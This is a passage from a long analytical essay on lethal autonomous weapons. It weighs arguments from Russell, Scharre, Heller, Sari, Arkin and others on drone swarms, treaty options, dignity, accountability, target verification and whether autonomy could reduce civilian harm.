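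That comparison looks weak now. David Petraeus, a former head of the CIA, said in September 2026 that defenders can take down 90% of drones (Hauschild, 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). Ukrainians also hang nets over miles of road, which is close to what Scharre had in mind. But Petraeus added that there was "no defence" against swarms, which both sides are still trying to build. Much of the defenders' current success comes from jamming, and a drone that makes all its decisions on board has no radio link to jam. Jamming also doesn't stop the drones that pilots now steer through a long optical fibre. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian prototype that would cut those fibres with spinning razor wire, but adds that every countermeasure can also be beaten.

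Choussat mainly argues that cities are hard to defend. Defenders have to install nets and other equipment beforehand, while an attacker can look for a place that has none, and buildings block defensive weapons that need a clear line of sight. Scharre was right that defences exist and can work very well around a base or a supply road, but they offer much less protection to the residents of a large city in peacetime. Even a defence that stops 90% of 10,000 drones lets 1,000 through.

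Scharre believed that governments could keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands, but that nothing could stop them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds. Russell largely agrees about the crude versions. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (May 2022), he wrote that people could convert camera drones into lethal autonomous weapons and that the software would inevitably spread around the world.

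Russell told the House of Lords committee that a ban could still work because it would apply to the weapons themselves, not the software. ISIS did convert civilian drones, but he doubted that it could have secretly built a factory to make millions of weapons. A group with a few dozen drones gains little from autonomy because it can find a few dozen pilots, who for now do the job better. The remaining dispute is whether weapons that governments mass-produce legally would reach such groups. The history of the AK-47 suggests they would. Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 to Libya, in breach of a UN embargo, also suggests that export controls would not stop the weapons from spreading for long, although that shipment went to a government's forces.

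In his last contribution to *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) mentioned two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and another with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi oil tanker. He predicted that such attacks would become larger and more autonomous, but he did not think they would grow large enough to deserve the name "weapons of mass destruction".

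So far he has been right about the scale. *Moving Targets*, a July 2025 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, identified modified consumer models, small piloted attack drones and long-range drones like the Iranian Shahed as the drones that matter most for counterterrorism. All were already in use in Ukraine. The most impressive covert drone attack took place in 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones close to major Russian air bases. In *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, Schneier asks what would prevent China from doing the same to American bases. But Ukraine had a state intelligence service to do the smuggling. A small group may find it harder to get thousands of weapons near a city unnoticed than to launch them.

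Some readers doubt that terrorists would want such weapons. A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found some comfort in knowing that trucks and rifles have been available for decades and that we know roughly how often terrorists use them. That record is a reasonable place to start, but every truck needs a driver who is willing to kill and probably to die, so it reflects a world in which mass murderers have to recruit. Russell worries that autonomous weapons would remove that need.

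The strongest evidence for his view comes from the Russian army rather than from terrorists. Its soldiers have used small drones to hunt civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Flyingpenguin's *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses* discusses this campaign and a UN inquiry of May 2025. People pilot most of these drones, so the number of attacks at any moment depends on the number of pilots. Russia is already testing software that could replace the pilots.

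A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist about a 2024 test of fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). The claim that the drones killed soldiers rests on that one account. If it is correct, an army has already used weapons of the kind Russell describes, though in a small test and not to kill civilians.

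Scharre noted in February 2018 that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed about how people and institutions would react to it. Events since then have supported Russell on the technology and, so far, Scharre on the politics. Tegmark made a stronger claim after the UN talks ended in November 2026, saying that the risks "are now our reality" and that slaughterbots "are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors" (Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026)). The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia supports the part about civilians, if "slaughterbot" can mean any autonomous weapon. But it belonged to one of the world's largest armies, and it killed far fewer people than the massacres in the film.

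### The comparison with biological weapons

Russell's best answer to people who say that great powers never give up useful weapons is that the United States gave up biological weapons. In 1966 several American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson in a letter that the country's research programme would end up helping its enemies, because biological weapons would become cheap and widespread once scientists had perfected them. President Richard Nixon came to agree and renounced the weapons in 1969, without waiting for any other country. Britain then helped start negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention.

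The same logic applies well to autonomous weapons, because a country with a huge lead in expensive weapons loses part of that lead when cheap ones become just as deadly. Choussat similarly expects drones to be only marginally useful to the great powers but much more useful to rogue states.

But Nixon gave up less than the comparison suggests. A political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that the major powers could renounce biological weapons because they had nuclear weapons, which served the same purpose better. So when the Soviet Union broke the treaty with a large secret weapons programme, the other members were not much less safe. The political scientist expects the major powers to keep autonomous weapons because they will probably do things that no existing weapon can.

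Drones also have far more military uses than biological weapons did. Armies use them to find targets, direct artillery and attack tanks, and Ukraine could hardly fight without them. Biological weapons were also easier to renounce because a disease may spread back to the country that released it. Choussat points out that a drone attack would stay within the city it was aimed at.

Controlling materials would also be difficult, because drones need nothing rare. Sanctions have not cut Russia off from the electronic parts it needs, because the same parts go into ordinary consumer goods. Russell answers that the Chemical Weapons Convention already deals with industrial chemicals that have peaceful uses, by monitoring for their diversion into weapons. Inspectors could monitor drone factories similarly. Inspections might catch a plant making millions of weapons, though this would be harder in a country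 that was openly making millions of piloted drones for a war.

Russell can avoid some of these objections because he applies the comparison mainly to small weapons aimed at people. He told the House of Lords committee that submarines and fighter aircraft raise different arguments. Armies have substitutes for small autonomous weapons, including piloted drones. The point about substitutes was a strong reply in 2015, but it is weaker now that jamming and a shortage of pilots are pushing armies from piloted drones towards autonomous ones.

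Nixon's example also differs from the present because he acted alone. A state could believe every step of Russell's argument and still not want to be the only one to disarm. Russell described the same problem in the race to build powerful AI in February 2026, when he said that the heads of the main companies each want to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally" (NDTV's *AI arms race is Russian roulette with humanity, warns top researcher*). On weapons, he had by then begun to look beyond the great powers. In 2022 he still hoped that the Americans and the British would come to recognize their own interests. In 2025 he told AFP that more than 100 countries opposed autonomous weapons and that there was a good chance of a majority for a ban in the UN General Assembly.

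The political scientist from Los Angeles proposes non-proliferation instead. The major powers would keep autonomous weapons but stop the most effective ones from spreading, and would offer security guarantees to countries that went without them. This would require less of the major powers than a ban, but it would still depend on controlling drone parts and software that are sold nearly everywhere.

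### Banning only the small weapons

If mass killing is the main danger, a treaty could ban only the weapons suited to it. Russell and others discussed such a compromise at Tegmark's house in 2019, which would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. They modelled it on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which also began with a worry about an arms race. A Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russian diplomats saw that other countries would copy it, and called the meeting that set a 400-gram minimum weight for exploding projectiles. Russell says the ban has held, at least approximately, ever since.

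Size matters because it limits how many drones can be carried. A drone that is ten times as long, wide and high as another takes up a thousand times the space, so a container that could hold a million small drones would hold only a thousand large ones. The large ones would also cost more and be easier to see and shoot down. An inspector can weigh a drone much more easily than determine what its software can do. Since larger autonomous weapons would stay legal, no major power would have to fear that a rival was secretly getting ahead.

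Russell objects that a treaty based on a weight limit would accept machines deciding whom to kill. He also thinks simple bans last longer. The ban on chemical weapons forbids states to use even tear gas in war, although many let their police use it at home, and he believes this simplicity is part of why the ban has been quite effective. A weight limit has no comparable moral force to help it withstand the pressure he expects from manufacturers.

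The war in Ukraine has added a practical problem. According to Choussat, the small attack drones there usually carry about a kilogram of explosive, so a limit of 400 grams would leave them legal. They are bulkier than the drones in the film, but they are cheap, factories make them by the million, and they kill people every day. A limit high enough to cover them would ban autonomous versions of the weapon that Ukraine relies on most. In 2019 negotiators could have set the limit below anything that armies cared about and still have banned most of what Russell feared, but by 2026 armies cared about some of the same weapons he feared.

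## Objections from dignity, responsibility and legal judgement

Stuart Russell's argument is about how many people a few attackers could kill. Three other objections would apply even if an army used one autonomous weapon against one enemy soldier: that a machine should not decide who dies, that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of its mistakes, and that the law of war requires people to make the legal judgements themselves.

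### Dignity

Peter Asaro made the argument from dignity in 2012, and Christof Heyns put a similar case to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. The argument is that killing is so grave that the killer owes the victim a considered decision. Nobody can make that decision properly without understanding what a human life is worth, and a machine that compares sensor readings with a pattern has no such understanding. On this view, killing people with an autonomous weapon wrongs them, even if they are enemy soldiers whom a rifleman could lawfully have shot.

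Better sensors would not answer this objection. Heyns later wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" could not do justice to the decision to use force, even if it was more accurate than a person. If software became better than people at telling civilians from soldiers, Asaro would have it advise soldiers but leave the decision to a person.

The usual reply is that armies already kill without this kind of consideration. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller gives many examples in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can attack any submarine within range. Heller says most drone strikes have targeted groups of unidentified men because they fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. People can understand the value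 of a life without thinking about it when they kill, and Heller argues that most soldiers in a firefight simply want to survive.

Heller also denies that the weapon decides anything. He argues that it follows rules that people gave it, so the person who launches it is the one who kills. Robert Sparrow, a leading opponent of the weapons, accepts that one could see them as tools.

These comparisons show that the dignity argument would condemn much of modern war as well as autonomous weapons. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because someone could consistently object to high-altitude bombing too. The cases also differ, because an officer who orders a barrage has concluded that the enemy in that place, at that time, is worth shelling. A weapon that hunts people in a city picks out individuals by a pattern, without anyone having reached a conclusion about that place and time.

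Heyns thought the worst part of being killed by an autonomous weapon was losing any hope of mercy. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring day and had forgotten he was exposed. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller uses the story to show that mercy to an enemy can lead to deaths later. He adds that the law does not require such mercy and that it is rare, since about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat.

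The law requires soldiers to spare enemies who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. The ICRC (2026) warns in a working paper that using weapons that target people could break this rule, and even the ban on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. Heller thinks a machine could recognise surrender, because surrender depends on an outward sign, such as raised hands or a white flag, rather than on what the soldier privately intends. This is a good answer for soldiers who can make such a sign, but the law also protects those who can't, such as an unconscious man lying beside his rifle.

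Heller calls the core of the dignity argument an article of faith, since no evidence could disprove it. But no evidence could disprove most other basic moral beliefs either, including the belief that fewer deaths are better. It is harder to decide what to do when these two beliefs conflict. Sparrow concedes that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, there would be a strong case for using them. Other philosophers who share his worries say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh those worries.

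The argument gives a reason to keep the decision with a person when the results would be similar, and to regulate weapons that target people more strictly than weapons that target tanks. It can't show by itself that an army should accept many more civilian deaths to preserve human judgement. It is stronger in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort and, as the ICRC notes, only when absolutely necessary. A police officer needs a reason to shoot that concerns the particular person, whereas a soldier may shoot someone for belonging to the enemy army.

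### The Martens clause

Campaigners turn the dignity argument into a legal one by invoking the Martens clause. The Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under the modern version, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants when no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

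Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies, so something can be unlawful even if no treaty forbids it. On a broad reading, humanity and public conscience are legal tests in their own right, and a weapon that fails them is already unlawful.

The broad reading has had little success against other weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice cited the clause in its opinion on nuclear weapons, but did not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle whether using drones is lawful.

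Public conscience is also hard to measure. In a poll across 28 countries, most adults opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war. But Heller cites an American survey in which the most common reason for favouring the weapons was that they would protect soldiers' lives, which is also a moral reason. Campaigners can use the clause to argue that governments ought to negotiate a treaty, but it is much weaker evidence that the weapons are illegal without one.

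### Who could answer for a mistaken strike

Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons with sophisticated AI would be unethical "unless someone can be held responsible for the decisions they make". He considered the programmer, the commander and the machine, and thought it would be unfair to blame any of them, a problem known as the responsibility gap. The more autonomously a weapon acts, the less its mistakes reflect what its programmer wrote or its commander ordered, and punishing the machine would be meaningless.

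One mistaken strike can show how large the gap is. Suppose a commander sends a drone over a valley for an hour to find and destroy enemy troop carriers. The drone mistakes a bus for one and kills 12 farm workers.

| Candidate | When blame would be fair | When it would be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Knew that the software confused buses with troop carriers and kept quiet | Tested it properly and told the army how often it went wrong |
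| Commander | Knew that buses used the road, or had seen the drone make the same mistake before | Had watched the valley, read the test results and had no reason to expect a bus |
| Drone | Never | Always, because it cannot understand blame or suffer punishment |

Existing law already assigns criminal responsibility for some of the harm autonomous weapons might do. A commander who uses one to kill civilians on purpose, or who knows that it is virtually certain to kill them, commits a war crime. Customary law sometimes also punishes recklessness, or knowingly running the risk, although the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A programmer who hid a known fault could be guilty of aiding and abetting.

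Some critics worry that so many people work on an autonomous weapon that each could blame another. Heller replies that a larger group makes it more likely that at least one person knew about a fault. Senior officers can't easily escape blame this way either. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, a UN tribunal held that prosecutors don't have to name the soldiers who committed a crime to convict their commander, as long as they can show that the soldiers belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

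If the programmer and the commander both did their jobs well and the weapon still hit the bus, nobody has committed a crime. The state is normally responsible when its forces break the law, even if nobody proves a guilty mind. But if its forces took every feasible step to check the target, the strike may not have broken the law at all, and the state might owe the families nothing. A government could still choose to compensate them, and a treaty could require it to.

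Heller accepts that this gap in responsibility exists but argues that it also exists when soldiers make mistakes. A gunner who attacks a bus, honestly mistaking it for a troop carrier, is not guilty of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. So autonomous weapons should be judged by whether they would make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

This answers the legal version of Sparrow's argument better than the moral one. After the gunner's mistake, someone who looked at the bus can say what they saw, and the army can discipline carelessness that falls short of a crime. After the drone's mistake, investigators have test results and computer logs. These could be better evidence than a frightened gunner's memory, but only if the army keeps them and lets someone see them.

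Autonomous weapons also change what people are responsible for. Suppose the software picks a wrong target in 1% of attacks and a commander orders 500 attacks. The commander should expect about five wrong strikes, and the chance of at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The commander can fairly say that a mistake was unlikely in any particular attack, but chose to accept that wrong strikes were almost certain across all 500. It is fair to ask the commander to justify that choice, even if nobody is to blame for the death of any particular person.

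The responsibility gap is therefore real but fairly narrow. It is a good reason to make armies record who approved each weapon, what error rate they accepted and what happened afterwards, but it is a weak reason for a ban unless one believes that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death in war, which has never been true.

### Whether an approver closes the gap

An army could try to close the gap by having an officer approve each strike. Suppose that in the case of the bus, the software showed an officer a box labelled "troop carrier" and the officer pressed "approve" 20 seconds later.

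An officer who approved a strike on a bus deserves some of the blame if the screen clearly showed passengers getting on and the officer could have refused. If the officer saw only the target's label, or had hundreds more targets to approve that morning, refusing this one would have taken luck. If the officer's approval would not have changed which targets the army struck, it does not make the officer responsible for them in any useful sense. It provides somebody to punish, and may protect the people who decided how little time and information the officer would get, even though they had more control over what happened to the bus.

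Heller would also assign responsibility earlier. He borrows the term "meaningful human certification" from the engineer M.L. Cummings for a process in which people choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish, before the attack, that the weapon can handle it at least as well as a soldier. Someone who has weeks to study test results can fairly be blamed for approving a bad weapon, unlike an officer who has 20 seconds to decide. Even with certification, nobody is to blame for the rare error that careful testing missed.

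An approver or certifier is also accountable only to the extent that the army allows. The missiles that hit the school in Minab were not autonomous, and many people had a role in the targeting, yet months later the Pentagon had not publicly said who was at fault.

### The duty to verify a target

The ICRC bases its objection on people's legal obligations. Machines may do technical work, but in the ICRC's view people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they must do so before launch.

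Sari thinks this misreads the duty to verify targets. The same 1977 treaty that contains the modern Martens clause requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking a military objective, and customary law imposes the same duty on states that never joined. Sari divides the duty into four tasks. For an attack on a mobile rocket launcher, someone has to:

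1. gather information about the object
2. assess how reliable the information is
3. establish that a rocket launcher is a lawful target
4. confirm that the object about to be hit is that rocket launcher.

The last task matters most for autonomous weapons. A soldier can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape under the trees is a launcher or a lorry. Courts have taken the same view. When a UN tribunal judged the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence argued that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, but the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals say that putting something on an approved target list does not discharge the duty, because the intelligence must stay current until the attack. The strike on the school in Minab would clearly fail that standard.

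The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to check that a target is military, but it doesn't require them to be right. In the 1970s, negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that every target was military. States still disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France's sets the standard at "reasonable certainty".

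When a commander launches a Harpy, an Israeli weapon that finds and attacks radars, the commander has no particular radar to verify yet. The commander can establish beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, which is the third task. But the weapon gathers and assesses some of the information itself, and only it can confirm that a given signal comes from a hostile radar. So even with careful planning, the commander can't fully fulfil the duty at launch.

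The Harpy's task is fairly easy because the signal it detects is also what makes the radar a target. Sari compares it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. This weapon would search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, classify each vehicle by features it had learned from examples, rank the candidates and track the one it selected. A vehicle's shape is only a clue to what it is, so correct identification depends much more on how well the software learned.

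### What the duty implies for delegation

If the duty remains after launch and only people may carry it out, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two international lawyers, accept that conclusion. The ICRC does not, because it wants to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Sari argues that the ICRC must therefore give up the claim that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

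Sari thinks the treaty makes people responsible for verification but does not require them to do every part of it themselves. Attackers must by law treat a person or object as civilian in case of doubt. A weapon that holds its fire whenever its confidence drops below a set level complies with this rule, provided that a reasonable commander would have accepted that level.

The ICRC could answer that a commander only has to do what is feasible. A commander who has watched an empty stretch of desert all morning and confines the weapon to it for ten minutes may have done everything feasible before launch. But this can't excuse every use. If another weapon would have let someone check the target, the commander can hardly say that checking was impossible, since the choice of weapon is what prevented it.

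Sari also accepts limits on delegation. The duty requires people to verify a target when they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine. If involving them would slow the attack so much that it became pointless, the army may leave all four tasks to a machine that is good enough. An officer who approves targets without checking them adds nothing by being human, because what matters is how well the target is verified, whether by a person or a machine.

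Proportionality is harder to delegate. Nobody can compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage until the target is known, and an autonomous weapon may find it long after launch. Sari describes three ways to deal with this:

- **Bring a person back in.** The weapon sends what it has found to someone who makes the assessment. This takes time and needs a working radio link, which jamming may have cut.
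- **Let the weapon assess it.** Sari writes that there is near-universal agreement that current AI systems are not good enough at the value judgements involved.
- **Have the weapon break off.** It abandons the attack whenever civilians might come to harm. This asks least of the software but makes the weapon much less useful, and even then it would be hard to avoid every risk to civilian buildings.

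The ICRC's claim that existing law reserves every legal assessment to people is thus hard to reconcile with its acceptance of weapons like the Harpy. Its practical advice is easier to defend, because tight limits on targets, area and time leave the machine less to verify and make it less likely that a bus will appear. States could also reserve these assessments to people in a new treaty. The June 2026 draft from the UN talks called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", but Sari notes that this could mean either that a person must make every assessment or only that a person must answer for it.

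### Heller's critique of the idealised human

Heller thinks opponents make an unfair comparison. When they say that machines lack human understanding, they have in mind a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. Heller argues that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat.

Heller's main example is one that Human Rights Watch used against the weapons. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them. Human Rights Watch argued that a person would understand what was happening, while a machine might see two armed people and a third running towards it. In Heller's more realistic version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. There is fighting all around, and the boys are 15. This soldier could easily mistake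 the mother's fear for anger, or fire before thinking.

Heller supports this with a large amount of psychological research:

- Students who were holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think that a man in a picture had one too.
- Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.
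- US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs under simulated combat stress did worse on mental tests than people who are drunk.
- Police officers whom researchers had made anxious shot about one in five of the suspects who were surrendering.

Mistakes in war show similar biases. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of civilians. They had taken its arches as a sign that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators who expected a car bomb ignored signs that they had the wrong car. Better training may not prevent such mistakes, because reviews by the US and Canadian armed forces found little that reliably reduces these biases in combat.

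Heller argues that a person supervising a machine brings the same weaknesses and some new ones, such as trusting it too much or, like the crew of the Vincennes, too little. He therefore wants people to certify weapons in advance, while rested, safe and unhurried, instead of controlling them in battle.

He is right that machines and soldiers should be judged by the same standard, but choosing an exhausted infantryman for the comparison favours the machine. Many autonomous weapons would replace a pilot watching a screen miles away or a staff officer at a headquarters, who may be tired but is not in immediate danger of being killed. An army could also keep those people and give them the better software, as Asaro suggests.

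His evidence about machines is weaker than his evidence about people. To show that software can recognise uniforms, he cites a Chinese system that sorted pictures of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78% accuracy. Those pictures did not show people hiding, covered in mud or dressed to deceive the camera. Software has improved since 2023, but soldiers will also learn to fool it. Every weapon with the same faulty target profile can also repeat the same error, whereas other soldiers usually don't repeat one soldier's mistake.

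Minab counts against the idea that people judge better before a battle. The senior commanders who went ahead despite alerts about old intelligence were not under fire, but they were in a hurry. An army in a hurry could certify a weapon just as carelessly.

### What Heller concedes

Heller claims that autonomous weapons will probably obey the law as well as soldiers in time, not that they can already. He admits that a person would do better than a machine in some versions of the toy-gun case. If the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing as clear as "toy", only someone who understands children and mothers is likely to realise that it is a game. He also accepts that machines struggle to judge how much military advantage a strike will bring, although he doubts that soldiers are much better at it. He agrees that nobody could be punished for some unforeseeable mistakes.

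Heller concedes that the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier to go to war. Voters in democracies turn against wars when their own soldiers die. Experiments in two Western countries found that support also falls as foreign civilian deaths rise, even when the victims belong to a different religion. If autonomous weapons spared both soldiers and foreign civilians, as he hopes, governments would lose two reasons to avoid war.

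Heller doesn't think this justifies a ban. The same objection applies to bombers, drones and every other weapon that keeps soldiers at a distance, and a ban would put the soldiers of a country defending itself, such as Ukraine, in more danger. But unlike the objections about accuracy, this one becomes stronger as the machines improve. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars more than twice as common, more civilians would die.

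## Whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian harm

Several years before the campaign to ban autonomous weapons began, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was designing software to make armed robots obey the law of war, in the hope that they could spare civilians. Governments that oppose a ban have since argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Stuart Russell, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this perhaps the most serious claim in favour of the weapons. If it is true, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

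### Arkin's case for robots that can wait

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons why robots might one day behave better in battle than soldiers. The most important is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees someone in a doorway holding an object may shoot at once, because waiting could be fatal. An army can replace a robot, so the robot could wait for a clearer view, even at the risk of being destroyed.

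Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, to combine information faster, and to feel no anger or panic. They could avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs under stress, which he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report abuses, and that its presence might make the soldiers behave better.

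It is a good argument that a robot can hold its fire because it doesn't need to protect itself, but most of it applies to any machine without a crew. The operator of a remotely piloted robot is also out of danger and can wait before firing. Autonomy adds to this advantage only when the operator can't react in time or has lost contact. Many of the weapons that armies now buy are also poorly suited to waiting. A small attack drone, for example, may have only minutes of battery left when it reaches its target.

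Arkin's other main argument is that soldiers often behave badly. He cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, meaning they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked someone, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
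| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

These answers are disturbing, but they are weak evidence on whether robots would kill fewer civilians. Most of them concern attitudes, and the abuse that respondents admitted to occurred in work that an armed drone would not take over. The answers also suggest simpler remedies. A third of the Marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their superiors had made it clear not to mistreat non-combatants, and an army could correct that without using robots.

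Some of Arkin's evidence counts against him. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, only 15% of whom had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed the 15% figure. But if soldiers often hesitate to kill, their hesitation probably saves some people they have mistaken for enemies, and a robot would not hesitate unless someone programmed it to.

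### The ethical governor

Arkin and his students built a prototype of the software that such a robot would need. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. One program proposes an attack, and the governor can block it before the weapon fires. It works in four steps:

1. It compares how certain the identification is with a minimum that people set before the mission.
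2. It checks the attack against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders require the attack. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
4. It looks for the way of attacking that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

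The team tested the governor in simulations. In one, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed it.

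In both cases, the simulation supplied the facts, including that the mourners were soldiers and that the building was a hospital, so it tested only whether software can apply rules to known facts. A real robot would first have to work out those facts from its sensors, which is harder. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

The taxi also shows how much depends on people's judgement. The governor used a scale of military importance from one to five. It allowed no harm to civilians or their property for a target rated one, and a high level of harm for a target rated five. The prototype's limits were illustrations, but somebody would have to set them in a real weapon. A government that rated every target five could kill many civilians without the governor blocking the attacks. The design also let operators override some rules. Communications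 of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when the Pentagon intended to use the system, "if ever".

### Why a ban could cost lives

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban carries an easily overlooked risk. If a treaty stopped research as well as use, nobody would ever find out how many civilians the weapons might have saved. They think supporters of a ban must accept responsibility for that risk. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called it "morally wrong" not to seek such gains in civilian protection. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) made the related argument that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the limits of today's technology, which may improve.

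This argument against a ban depends on autonomous weapons making fewer mistakes than soldiers doing the same job. If they do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. For example, if soldiers hit civilians by mistake in 5% of attacks and machines did so in 2%, a ban would lead to 30 more mistaken strikes over 1,000 attacks.

One problem with the comparison is that the soldier has no software. An army could instead give the soldier the same software, as Asaro proposes, and let either the soldier or the software stop an attack. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about one attack in 1,000 (0.05 × 0.02), compared with 20 for the machine alone. That estimate is much too optimistic because of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to software. But even if the soldier approved every attack, there would be no more mistaken strikes than with the machine alone, as long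 as the soldier could not order an attack that the software had rejected.

A ban would lead to more deaths mainly in cases where a person can't take part in the decision to fire, because the attack is too fast or the radio link has failed, and where the army would do more harm without an autonomous weapon. Such cases exist, but they are only some of the cases that Arkin, Anderson and Waxman have in mind.

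### The American submission to the UN

The United States officially made the argument in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks. It described five ways technology could protect civilians and urged states to encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), it suggested that the experts start by cataloguing examples of such uses.

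| Proposed benefit | American examples | Does it need an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that make themselves harmless | Anti-aircraft shells that destroy themselves before they fall to the ground | No |
| Knowing where civilians are | Project Maven's analysis of drone video | No |
| Predicting the effects of a strike | Software that estimates civilian harm in minutes instead of hours or days | No |
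| Automatic targeting | Guided missiles, and munitions that detect tanks | Sometimes |
| Less need to fire in self-defence | Robots that scout ahead of a patrol, and guns that shoot down incoming rockets | Only for the guns |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave most of these benefits in place. An army could still use software to find the civilians near a bridge and then have an officer decide whether to bomb it. Even the paper's main examples of automatic targeting are missiles that find the target "the human operator intends to hit", which the Pentagon itself does not count as autonomous. The paper is good evidence that computers can make attacks less harmful, but it includes little about letting them choose the target.

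### Precision weapons as a precedent

The paper's best historical example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked it for seven years, with hundreds of sorties and bombs, before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. A more accurate weapon lets an army use fewer and smaller bombs, both of which protect people nearby.

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, adds that Human Rights Watch has described using precision-guided weapons in cities as a moral imperative. He thinks this contradicts its call to ban autonomous weapons before research has established whether they would protect civilians better. But Human Rights Watch can consistently support precision-guided weapons aimed by people while opposing weapons that select their own targets.

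Accuracy also doesn't protect people whom an officer wrongly targets or whose deaths an officer accepts. The missiles that hit the school in Minab were accurate. In August 2026 Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, drew attention to a Pentagon report that accepted that two US strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). One of the strikes hit a port. The United States has some of the most accurate weapons in the world, yet the combined civilian toll was among the largest it has officially acknowledged in recent times.

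### Accuracy in tests and in the field

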